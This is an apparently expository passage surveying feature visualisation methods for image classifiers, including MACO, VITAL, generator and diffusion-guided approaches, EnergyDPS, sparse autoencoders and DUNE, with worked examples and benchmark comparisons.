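In the four-pixel row, the edge consists entirely of a wave four pixels long, and the checkerboard entirely of a wave two pixels long. If the magnitudes are fixed at those of the edge, no choice of phases can produce the checkerboard, because changing the phase only slides the longer wave along the row. The activation peaks at 4 when that wave matches the edge.

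MACO has no penalty weight to choose and half as many variables as a full Fourier search. Unlike total variation, it also leaves a natural amount of fine detail in the image. But that amount is the same for every neuron, whether it responds to clear sky or dense foliage. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum, for instance to expose a misleading feature that the network relies on.

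They justify fixing the magnitudes by citing five studies of human vision, which they take to show that people recognise objects by phase. But one of the five argues that people use amplitude, another word for magnitude, to categorise scenes rapidly.

MACO still applies two random transformations at each of the search's 256 steps. It adds noise of up to 0.1 to the pixel values and passes only a random crop to the network, enlarged to full size. The crop covers a quarter of the image on average.

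### Transparency maps

Computed images often contain repeated patterns and areas that hardly matter to the neuron. MACO fades these areas out with a transparency map. To make the map, it averages the pixel gradients from all the steps. Areas with large average gradients stay opaque and the rest become transparent. This requires no extra gradient calculations, because the computer already has to find the pixel gradients to get the gradients for the phases.

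The map is a form of attribution applied to the computed image. It shows where changes affected the activation most during the search, so the viewer can concentrate on those places. It does not alter the search, so a repeated pattern that affects the activation stays visible.

### The benchmark

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with two older methods, a Fourier search in the style of *Feature Visualization* and a search on pixels, each with ten kinds of transformation. For each method and network, they computed 500 images, one for each of 500 ImageNet classes. Two of the networks were transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and one was convolutional (ResNetV2). They used three scores:

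- Plausibility is the distance between a computed image and real photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the whole set of computed images with a set of real photographs, using the last layer of a separate network, Inception v3. Lower is better.
- Transferability is the accuracy of six other classifiers on the computed images. Higher is better.

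In the table, the three figures in each cell are for FlexiViT, ViT and ResNetV2, in that order. The transferability figures are averages over the six classifiers.

| Method | Plausibility | FID | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1473 / 1097 / 1248 | 231 / 242 / 313 | 81% / 64% / 91% |
| Fourier search | 1815 / 1817 / 1837 | 250 / 258 / 318 | 40% / 40% / 38% |
| Pixel search | 1866 / 1920 / 1933 | 247 / 269 / 346 | not reported |

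MACO has the best result on all three scores, though its FID on ResNetV2 is less than 2% better than the Fourier search's. Plausibility and FID both measure resemblance to real photographs, and MACO partly builds in that resemblance by copying their spectrum. Transferability is more informative because it shows that the images contain class features that other networks recognise. But it would undervalue an accurate picture of a feature found in only one network. The three scores apply only to output neurons, which have a known class to compare with.

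In a separate test on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's components one after another. Removing the crops raised the FID the most, by 91 points. With only the fixed magnitudes left, the FID was 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of a Fourier search without transformations. MACO's advantage in FID therefore seems to come from combining fixed magnitudes with crops, not from the magnitudes alone. The fixed magnitudes alone did have a better plausibility score than the Fourier search, 707 against 736 (lower is better).

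In the same test, the full method's readable images reached a lower class score, 5.1 compared with 11.7 for the fixed magnitudes alone. Fel and colleagues conclude that images close to natural ones do not necessarily excite the neuron most. They also found that MACO's images helped human participants more than Fourier images did.

### How later work uses and judges MACO

Researchers have used MACO as a component of larger systems. In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) applies it to concepts, which are directions that a separate method extracts from a layer. He presents the results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ResNet in an interactive display.

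Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use MACO to explain single predictions. They pick the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, compute one image that excites all six, and look for the text that best matches it. To check the images, they fed them back to the classifier. Accuracy was 92% for the convolutional network ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. When they chose six sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons, the transformer's accuracy rose to 99% and ResNet-50's fell to 83%. Fixing the magnitudes was evidently not enough for the transformer, and the choice of what to maximise mattered a great deal. Yamauchi and colleagues think transformers mix features across neurons more than convolutional networks do.

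Zhou and colleagues are more critical of MACO's images. They used MACO as a baseline for 100 learned features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Human raters, who did not know which method had produced each image, gave the MACO images an average of 1.92 out of 4 for interpretability. They also report that the images often had high-frequency artefacts, which is odd because MACO fixes the strength of every frequency. Their appendix seems to describe optimising pixels, so the baseline may not have been the phase-only method.

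In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found MACO's class images repetitive and hard to interpret on ResNet50 and a large vision transformer, although their own method keeps the transparency map and a total variation penalty. The random crops may partly explain the repetition. Each step uses only about a quarter of the image, so the score is higher when every part of the image contains something that excites the neuron.

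## Using image models and real-image statistics as a guide

Smoothness penalties and fixed frequency spectra control an image's texture, but not how the parts of an object fit together. Nguyen and colleagues describe images generated for a "bell pepper" output that show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or the search method may have caused the scattering, because changing pixels one by one makes it easier to add another piece than to build a whole pepper.

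Researchers have guided feature visualisation with more information about real images, either from a trained image model or from a set of photographs. With either guide, if the image produced for a neuron shows a leaf behind a ladybug, the leaf may come from the guide rather than from what the neuron detects.

### Searching the codes of a generator

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, its code, into an image. In 2016, Nguyen and several co-authors trained one to rebuild photographs from the 4,096 activations that each photograph produces in one of CaffeNet's later layers. A second network, trained to tell the rebuilt images from real ones, pushed the generator to make more realistic images.

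Activation maximisation can then search for a code *h* instead of an image:

*h*\* = argmax [*a*(*G*(*h*)) − *R*(*h*)]

Here *G*(*h*) is the image the generator produces from the code *h*, and *R* is a small penalty on large code values. The gradient runs back from the neuron through the network under study, then through the generator to the code.

A CaffeNet image has 154,587 colour values, but the generator's input code has only 4,096 numbers. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels at once, so an outline and its shading can move together. The search can't reach images that the generator can't produce, which include most noise.

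The results had more natural colours and better overall shapes than those of earlier methods, though Nguyen and colleagues call this a subjective judgement. They also had little variety and looked much like the nine real photographs that excited each unit most. A follow-up method added a learned measure of realism and some random noise at every step. Written for an image rather than a code, its update is

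*x* ← *x* + *ε*₁ ∂log *p*(*y*|*x*)/∂*x* + *ε*₂ ∂log *p*(*x*)/∂*x* + noise

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image among natural images and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the network assigns to the chosen class. The first term makes the class more probable and the second makes the image more natural. Because of the noise, the search doesn't settle on one best image. It draws varied images, roughly in proportion to *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*).

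### Matching the activations of real photographs

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, changes an image until the activations inside the network have the same distribution as those for a set of reference photographs. It uses no generator and does not maximise an activation. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the 50 patches of training images that activate it most, each from a different image.

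The comparison works by sorting. Suppose a channel has four positions, and the image under construction gives the activations (6, 2, 5, 3). Two reference photographs give (0, 8, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1, 2).

1. Sort each reference from low to high, which gives (0, 0, 1, 8) and (0, 1, 2, 4).
2. Average the two lists rank by rank, which gives (0, 0.5, 1.5, 6).
3. Hand out these averages as targets, the highest going to the position with the highest activation. The targets are (6, 0, 1.5, 0.5).
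4. Average the squared differences: (0 + 4 + 12.25 + 6.25) / 4 = 5.625.

Reducing this loss leaves the strongest activation unchanged and weakens the other three. Maximising the channel would have raised all four, which is how repeated patterns arise. VITAL allows a pattern to repeat only where it also repeats in the photographs.

Sorting ignores where in the image an activation occurs, so the object can appear anywhere, but its parts can also end up in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues attribute an unrealistic image of a Persian cat to the loss of local detail in the matching. People found images of complicated subjects, such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners, hard to recognise.

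The full loss sums these differences over several layers and adds small penalties on total variation and large pixel values. For a class picture, the class affects the loss only through the choice of photographs, because the loss has no term for the class's output neuron. The picture therefore shows how the network represents typical photographs of the class, which may not be what raises the class score.

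The reference images for an inner neuron that detects ears may be full of grass, because animals often stand on it, and plain matching would copy the grass. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore also uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides a neuron's activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance before sorting, which should reduce the grass's contribution to almost nothing.

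VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a picture of a class and 2 to 3 minutes for an inner neuron. MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency, takes 23 to 28 seconds for a class picture. DeepInversion, which raises a class score while also matching feature statistics, takes 1 to 3 minutes.

Görgün and colleagues computed pictures for each ImageNet class from three random starts. They checked whether ResNet50, the network under study, assigned each picture to its class, and whether CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, matched it to the right class name. In this test they calculated FID from ResNet50's activations.

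| Method on ResNet50 | Correct according to ResNet50 | Correct according to CLIP | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 69.1% | not applicable |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images almost as often as real photographs. For the transformer ViT-L-32, it recognised 56% of VITAL's images, 18% of MACO's and 66% of the photographs. The FID scores are weaker evidence, because VITAL is designed to match activations of this kind. MACO's low scores are surprising, because other classifiers recognised most of its images in its developers' own tests. Its performance evidently depends a good deal on the network and the settings.

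One comparison paired computed images for 90 inner neurons with the 50 real images that excited each neuron most. On average, a VITAL image activated the neuron more than the real image did in about 56% of pairings, while a MACO image did so in only 26%. So a constrained search for a maximum can end with an image that activates the neuron much less than real photographs do.

In one study, 58 people rated pictures of ten classes and ten inner neurons and described others in their own words. VITAL's pictures received far more high ratings than the alternatives. Descriptions of VITAL's pictures were also closer to the true class, as scored by a text-comparison model, with a median advantage of more than 0.2. VITAL also did better, but by much less, in a second study that asked 42 people to judge which changes to an image would affect a neuron. For nine inner neurons, they were right 95% of the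 time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with a Fourier search.

### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Many such models also take a text prompt, which a text encoder converts into vectors of numbers. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, search for the prompt whose images most excite a neuron:

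*t*\* = argmax E[*a*(*G*(*z*, *t*))]

Here *G* is the diffusion model, *t* is the prompt and the average is over the starting noise *z*. Each round draws new noise so that the prompt works for many images. A fast version of the diffusion model needs fewer than ten denoising steps, so it is practical to backpropagate through all of them.

The search adjusts the prompt's vectors directly, and the result usually doesn't correspond to actual words. An experimenter can keep part of the prompt fixed, such as "a texture of", to see which textures raise a class score.

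Pennisi and colleagues asked 100 computer science students to rate from 1 to 5 how closely each picture resembled the highlighted part of a real photograph. DiffExplainer's pictures averaged 3.08, and those from an older method that amplifies a feature in an existing image averaged 2.40. The researchers admit that the search is unstable and that some starting points lead to unclear images.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for real words instead. The language model BERT fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion draws the result. The search adjusts an extra input to BERT so that its words produce images to which the classifier assigns a high class probability. At first the gradient was too weak by the time it reached BERT, so DEXTER records which word has worked best on average in each blank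 and trains BERT to favour it. A vision-language model then captions the images and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on.

To test the words, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt for 30 classes and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. In half of the classes, people had judged the classifier's five strongest features to be context, such as the snow around a dog sled, while in the other half all five belonged to the object.

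| Prompt | Classes recognised by context | Classes recognised by the object |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41 | 79 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33 | 48 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 |

DEXTER hardly improves on using the class name as the prompt when the classifier relies on the object itself, because Stable Diffusion can already generate a recognisable tiger, for example, from its name. The search takes about ten minutes per class and is worthwhile when the classifier relies on context, although results varied widely between classes.

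### The distribution closest to natural images

Zhou and colleagues ask for a whole distribution of images instead of one best image. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of image *x* among natural images and *s*(*x*) the activation it produces. They look for a distribution *q* whose average activation is at least *m*, but which otherwise stays as close to *p* as possible. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

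KL(*q*‖*p*) = sum over all images of *q*(*x*) log[*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)]

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The answer is the tilted distribution

*q*ᵦ(*x*) = *p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*)) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and *β* is set so that the average activation is exactly *m*. (If natural images already average *m* or more, *β* is zero and nothing changes.)

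To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve it for log *p*(*x*) and substitute the result into the divergence. For any distribution *q*,

KL(*q*‖*p*) = KL(*q*‖*q*ᵦ) + *β* × (average activation under *q*) − log *Z*

If *q* meets the requirement, the middle term is at least *βm*. The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *q*ᵦ. So no other permitted distribution is as close to *p* as *q*ᵦ.

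For example, suppose there are only three natural images and one noise image, and *β* is 1.

| Image | *p* | Activation *s* | *p* × exp(*s*) | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.30 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.22 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 5 | 1.484 | 0.49 |
| Noise | 10⁻⁹ | 12 | 0.00016 | 0.00005 |

The average activation rises from 0.23 to 2.87, mostly because the rare image becomes 49 times more probable. Maximising activation alone would select the noise image, but sampling from *q* produces it about once in 19,000 draws.

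The divergence of *q* from *p* is 1.75. A distribution that mixed only the common and noise images to get the same average would have a divergence of 4.49, because it would have to raise the noise image's probability from one in a billion to 24%.

This protection depends on *β*. The noise image has a probability of about 10% at *β* = 2 and 99% at *β* = 3. As *β* grows, sampling from the tilted distribution approaches pure maximisation.

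The follow-up to the 2016 generator method targeted a similar distribution. If *s* is the logarithm of the class probability *p*(*y*|*x*) and *β* is 1, the tilted distribution is proportional to *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*).

### Drawing images from the tilted distribution

EnergyDPS, a method by Zhou and colleagues, uses a diffusion model as a stand-in for *p*. At each denoising step, the model predicts the finished image from the current noisy one. EnergyDPS computes the neuron's activation for this prediction, finds the activation's gradient with respect to the noisy image, and adds a multiple of that gradient to the ordinary denoising step. The method needs no prompt or extra training.

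The result only approximates *q*ᵦ. Exact sampling would require calculating how tilting changes the distribution at every level of noise, which nobody can do for real images. EnergyDPS also turns the guidance off whenever the activation passes a preset cap, which moves the result further from the formula.

EnergyDPS scored highest in the blind ratings of DINOv3 features, averaging 2.92 out of 4, compared with 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The features came from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and Zhou and colleagues had tuned the methods to reach similar activations, around 16. Only four people rated the pictures, and they disagreed considerably. One scored EnergyDPS at 3.57 and MACO at 1.02, while another gave them 2.90 and 2.77. Two AI models that rated the same pictures also scored EnergyDPS highest.

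On one high-end processor, generating an image took 48 seconds with MACO, 96 with EnergyDPS and 217 with DiffExplainer. Searching all of ImageNet for the top-activating examples took over an hour.

The equation for KL(*q*‖*p*) also implies that any distribution a prompt can produce, if it reaches the required activation, is further from natural images than *q*ᵦ by at least KL(*q*‖*q*ᵦ). This gap may be small for an output with a name, such as "tiger", and large for an inner feature without one. In a trial on one such inner feature, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods. DiffExplainer reached high activations, but the raters could rarely tell what its pictures had in common.

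### What the image model adds to the picture

The tilted distribution brings back the ladybug-on-a-leaf problem. Suppose a neuron responds only to ladybugs. Suppose also that 0.9% of natural images show a ladybug on a leaf and 0.1% show one elsewhere. Both kinds of image produce the same activation, so tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Even with a perfect sampler, nine out of ten ladybug pictures will still contain a leaf.

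Zhou and colleagues want to know how a feature changes the distribution of natural images, so they would not count this as an error. But they concede that a natural-image prior can favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to how the network works.

Generating images at several guidance strengths can help show what a feature detects. For one feature, weak guidance produced green surfaces with lines like those of a tennis court, and strong guidance produced a tennis ball against varying backgrounds. The ball seems to drive the highest activations. The court may activate the feature weakly, or it may only appear with the ball in photographs.

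In one experiment, they added a text prompt describing a great white shark as a second source of guidance and increased its strength while holding the feature's activation between 16 and 18. The content of the pictures changed drastically, which shows how little the activation alone determines. They conclude that explanations of inner features should not include an outside objective such as a prompt or a class score. But the result applies to the diffusion model as well. If very different images excite a feature equally, something other than the feature must determine which one is generated, and in plain EnergyDPS that is the diffusion model and chance.

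Zhou and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and a second hardly changed. They take the drop as a sign that a narrow prior distorts explanations. But both scores were higher than MACO's, even though the features had not been chosen for any connection to faces. Measures of image quality evidently don't show whether a picture explains the feature.

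Görgün and colleagues don't use a generative model because it can add details of its own. But VITAL's reference photographs can also introduce unrelated details, since a leaf that appears in nearly all 50 becomes part of the target. To address this, they use the relevance weighting. In one example, a background channel is highly active but has almost no relevance to an ear detector. The evidence is individual pictures, not a count of how often the weighting removes the background, and it depends on the attribution method being right. Their main class pictures don't use the weighting. When they tried it on the mushroom class "agaric", little remained but the cap, and they describe the result as more faithful to the classifier but harder for people to interpret.

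When 20 photographs of other classes were mixed into the references, CLIP recognised 47% of the pictures instead of 67%, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class. The network's own classification therefore can't be relied on to detect material that the references introduce.

Pennisi and colleagues raise the objection against the 2016 generator, arguing that it can only reproduce the kinds of images it was trained on and so hides the classifier's reliance on context. For CaffeNet's "bee" output, the generator produced bees, while DiffExplainer produced flowers with no bee. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees, but no sled.

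DiffExplainer's image model is not neutral either, because it has biases from its own training data. But it can easily draw a bee, so a picture without one is hard to attribute to those biases. Surprising pictures like this are better evidence about the classifier than expected ones. An unstable search could also have missed the bee, so it would be worth testing CaffeNet on photographs of flowers without bees.

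Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER more directly by giving the search a misleading start, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The classifier recognised 77 of 100 images on average, compared with 75 without the misleading start. The search can evidently recover from a bad first word, but this doesn't test what Stable Diffusion adds when it draws the final image.

Next they added the most prominent visual cue from each of DEXTER's reports to a prompt with the class name. The average rose from 65 to 81 images out of 100. Twenty classes improved, seven were already at 100, and three got worse, including "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing. The cues clearly matter to the classifier, at least in images made by Stable Diffusion, though adding a phrase to the prompt may also change other parts of the picture.

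DEXTER also did well on a set of bird photographs in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. Without access to the photographs, it found words that describe the setting and don't name a bird: "fence, woods, jungle, backyard" for land birds and "seas, sea, lake, harbor" for water birds.

Planting a bias in a classifier gives researchers a partly known answer to check a method against. Pennisi and colleagues trained an age classifier on faces in which each age group came from a single ethnicity, and DiffExplainer's pictures showed those ethnicities. Carnemolla and colleagues trained an age classifier on data in which men were overrepresented among people in their twenties. DEXTER's report mentioned the men only as a "slight focus", after two supposed biases that the experimenters had not planted, concerning skin tone and idealised facial features. Those two could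 come from the classifier, from the faces that Stable Diffusion tends to generate, or from the language model that wrote the report.

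## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A computed image can be accurate and still leave out half of what a neuron detects. Suppose *x*₁ measures how much an image resembles a cat's face, *x*₂ measures how much it resembles the body of a car, and a neuron's activation is

*a* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂)

If neither number can be negative and *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 1, the activation has two equal peaks, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (0.8, 0.6) the gradient is (1, 0), so a search that starts there moves towards the pure cat and the car fades out. A search that starts with more car than cat ends at the pure car, so either search produces a picture of only one of the two things the neuron responds to.

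Repeating the search from random noise helps only if both peaks are easy to reach. If the activation is max(3*x*₁, *x*₂), about four in five random starts lead to the cat. The imbalance may be worse in real networks, since most of Erhan and colleagues' nine random starts per neuron led to roughly the same image.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* uses real photographs to choose the starting points. For an output neuron of CaffeNet, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that excite it most. The method for an output neuron is:

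1. Run each photograph through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
3. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that puts photographs with similar lists close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
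6. Start activation maximisation from each of the ten averages.

For the "grocery store" output, separate starts gave images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. These are facets, different kinds of input that excite the same neuron. Separate starts also made the images more coherent. Without them, one part of an image may develop towards a red pepper and another towards a green one.

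The network classified some of the computed grocery-store images more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store". Real photographs in the grocery-store class are ambiguous in the same way, because many show only fruit.

The method always returns ten pictures, however many facets the neuron has, and it provides no starting point for a facet missing from the photographs. Olah and colleagues thought the method had limited success.

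### Forcing the images to differ

Their alternative in *Feature Visualization* is to compute several images together and penalise them for being alike. The comparison uses the channels of one layer. For each pair of channels *i* and *j*, it multiplies their activations position by position and adds up the products:

*G*ᵢⱼ = sum over positions of (activation of *i*) × (activation of *j*)

These sums form a Gram matrix, a tool borrowed from programs that copy the style of a painting. It records which patterns occur together but not where they are in the image.

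For example, a layer might have one channel for fur and one for metal, each with two positions. If the fur activations are (2, 1) and the metal activations are (0, 0), the only non-zero entry in the matrix is the fur-with-fur entry, which is 5. Moving the fur so that its activations are (1, 2) gives the same matrix. If the metal activations are (2, 1) and the fur activations are (0, 0), the 5 is in the metal-with-metal entry instead.

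The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 for the two fur images and 0 for fur and metal. The search maximises

(sum of the activations) − *w* × (sum of the similarities over all pairs of images)

For the cat-or-car neuron, we can apply the cosine directly to *x*₁ and *x*₂. Two identical cats score 2 − *w* and a cat and a car score 2, so showing both scores higher for any positive weight *w*.

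The same pressure can also produce misleading images. If the neuron responds only to cats, two identical cats still score 2 − *w*, and a cat and a car score 1. With a weight above 1, the search will add a car that doesn't excite the neuron. Olah and colleagues warn that the images may contain such unrelated artefacts or differ in unnatural ways. Their images for a neuron that responds to balls showed several types of ball but didn't cleanly separate footballs from tennis balls. Checking each image's activation separately is therefore worthwhile.

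EnergyDPS samples varied images rather than searching for one, so it can also show several facets of a neuron. However, it will seldom show a facet that is rare in natural images.

### Facets of one idea, or separate ideas?

The diversity term also produced the pictures of cats, foxes and cars for one GoogLeNet neuron. That neuron is polysemantic, because no ordinary word covers all three. The word "ball" covers everything in the ball neuron's pictures, so that neuron has several facets of one concept.

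A neuron can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* mentions a cell in a human brain that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry in costume and to her printed name. The pictures and the name look almost nothing alike, but they refer to the same person.

The distinction between one concept and several also depends partly on the words people have. Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe a channel in Stable Diffusion whose computed images mix eyes, noses, paws and feathers. They treat it as polysemantic, but its real examples all show dogs, cats or bears, so it could equally be a general animal detector. Barez and colleagues' causal condition also requires that changing the neuron's activation affects the model's behaviour for both concepts, which pictures alone can't establish.

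### Three features in two neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons could store three features as follows:

| Feature present | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ball | 0 | 1 |

Suppose neuron 1 responds to cats and cars, and neuron 2 to cars and balls. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats these responses as a table of weights that maps features to neurons. A polysemantic neuron is one with nonzero weights for more than one feature.

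A later neuron can still detect cars. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two activations, max(0, 3*h*₁ + 4*h*₂ − 4) equals 1 for a car and 0 for a cat or a ball. But a cat and a ball together produce the activations (1, 1), so the car detector gives 3. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If two neurons represent one feature as (0.6, 0.8) and another as (0.8, 0.6), both neurons are polysemantic even though each feature could have its own neuron. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that neurons in an untrained network may be polysemantic too. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

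### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

In a real network, nobody has the table. Researchers can record the activations for many inputs and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to work out the features from them. Its encoder turns a layer's activations *h* into a longer list *z*, with one number for each dictionary item, and its decoder rebuilds the activations:

*z* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz*

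Each column of *D* is the direction of one item, such as (0.6, 0.8) for the car. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the values in *z*)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second favours using few items. For instance, the activations (0.6, 0.8) could come from a car at strength 1, or from a cat at strength 0.6 and a ball at strength 0.8. Both reconstructions are exact, but the values in *z* add up to 1 for the car and 1.4 for the pair, so the car has the lower loss.

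The columns of *D* usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every value in *z* and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without using fewer items.

For the three features, this encoder works whenever exactly one of them is present at full strength:

- cat: max(0, 2.5*h*₁ − 1.5)
- car: max(0, 3*h*₁ + 4*h*₂ − 4)
- ball: max(0, 5*h*₂ − 4)

A car at half strength gives the activations (0.3, 0.4), however, and all three items are then zero. The reconstruction misses the car completely.

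The penalty on *z* also makes active items too weak. With one feature at strength 1, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + *λz*, which is lowest at *z* = 1 − *λ*/2 rather than at 1. Top-*k* autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest values. Other problems are harder to remove. Barez and colleagues report that 10–50% of the items in a poorly tuned autoencoder may rarely or never become active, and that several items may represent the same feature.

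### Computing an image for a direction

Activation maximisation works on a direction with little change. For the car, the search maximises 0.6*h*₁(*x*) + 0.8*h*₂(*x*), and the gradient is the same weighted sum of the two neurons' gradients. Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron in this way and got a black and white mosaic. For an item in an SAE, the search maximises the item's value in *z*, as in Flovik's golf-ball example.

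Even if a direction represents only one thing, an image optimised for that direction may show something else. An image that drives neuron 1 to an activation of 5 and leaves neuron 2 at 0 gives the car item a value of 11, although the image contains only cat. Training fits the encoder to activations from ordinary inputs, but a strong search can produce activations far beyond those.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared channels with SAE features in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapted to painting styles. They tuned their method on 30 channels of one layer and 30 features from an SAE trained on that layer. A channel or feature may play different roles at different denoising steps, so for each one they searched separately at up to three steps where it was often among the most active.

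The channels mostly gave unclear pictures. One produced butterfly shapes at one step and noise at two others. The searches did excite the channels, though. One channel reached an activation of 14.3, against a normal range of 3–5, and another reached 11.7, against a normal range of 2.5–3.5.

One SAE item consistently produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Its real examples showed different objects with the same diagonal composition, a pattern that would be hard to notice from the examples alone. The search started from generated images with no consistent diagonal, so they don't explain the result. Another item produced a human figure at two of its three steps and nearly plain images at the third.

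This is encouraging evidence for SAE items, but Szokalski and Modrzejewski presented selected cases. They also constrained channels and items in different ways, which may explain part of the difference.

### Testing what a direction does

A readable picture doesn't show that the network uses the direction. In SALVE, Flovik tested this by changing the weights of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. To suppress an item, he multiplied each weight in the final layer by

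max(0, 1 − *α*|*c*|)

where *c* is the contribution of the weight's input neuron to the item's direction and *α* sets the strength of the change. Suppressing the main "church" item reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on other classes. In a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, the prediction changed from "church" to "golf ball".

Another neuron responded to church towers and to the tower-like shape of old petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected how well it recognised churches, presumably because churches have other recognisable parts.

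These tests show that the items affect the classifier's decisions, but the setting was favourable because the autoencoder worked on the activations just before the final decision, where the ten classes are already well separated. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, different classes shared more of the items. Autoencoders trained from different random starts learned different sets of items, although suppressing them had similar effects.

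### Splitting a neuron without losing anything

An SAE's reconstruction is only approximate, so its features may leave out part of what the neurons compute. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing a neuron's incoming weights among several subunits.

For example, a neuron might have weights (2, 3, 1) on earlier neurons that detect fur, metal and edges. A cat produces activations (2, 0, 1) in those earlier neurons, and a car produces (0, 2, 1). Multiplying each activation by its weight gives the contributions (4, 0, 1) for the cat and (0, 6, 1) for the car.

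1. Collect the inputs that excite the neuron most and calculate these contributions for each.
2. Scale every list of contributions to length 1 and group similar lists. Here this gives a cat group and a car group.
3. Give each weight to the group where its contribution clearly dominates, and divide it equally if none does. The cat subunit gets (2, 0, 0.5) and the car subunit gets (0, 3, 0.5).
4. Add the subunits' activations together before passing the result on.

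For the cat, the subunits give 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 5. For the car, they give 0.5 and 6.5, which add up to the original 7. The sum is exact for every input because the subunits' weights, and any biases, add up to the original ones.

Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, using eight times as many subunits or dictionary items as neurons. In the table, coherence measures how similar a unit's top-activating examples are, and predictability measures how well a single concept predicts its activation across the whole image set. The last two columns show how much of the variation in the original activations each method reproduces and how accurate a classifier is when given the result.

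| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Variation reproduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Basic SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |

The SAEs with the clearest items lose 10–15% of the variation, while the SAE that loses almost none has items that are less coherent than the neurons. DUNE does well on both coherence and preserving variation, although a panel of three AI models ranked another method, semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, slightly higher for coherence.

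The perfect reconstruction follows from the arithmetic and would hold for any division of the weights. DUNE also assumes that different concepts reach a neuron through different earlier neurons. If an earlier neuron already responds to both cats and cars, dividing the weights can't separate the two concepts. Because the method treats each neuron separately, subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept.

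Both approaches depend on the images that researchers supply. If something is missing from those images, an SAE is unlikely to learn an item for it, and DUNE can't form a group for it. DUNE's results varied less between repeated runs on the same data, with an average similarity of 92%, compared with 87% for the archetypal SAE, which was designed for stability.

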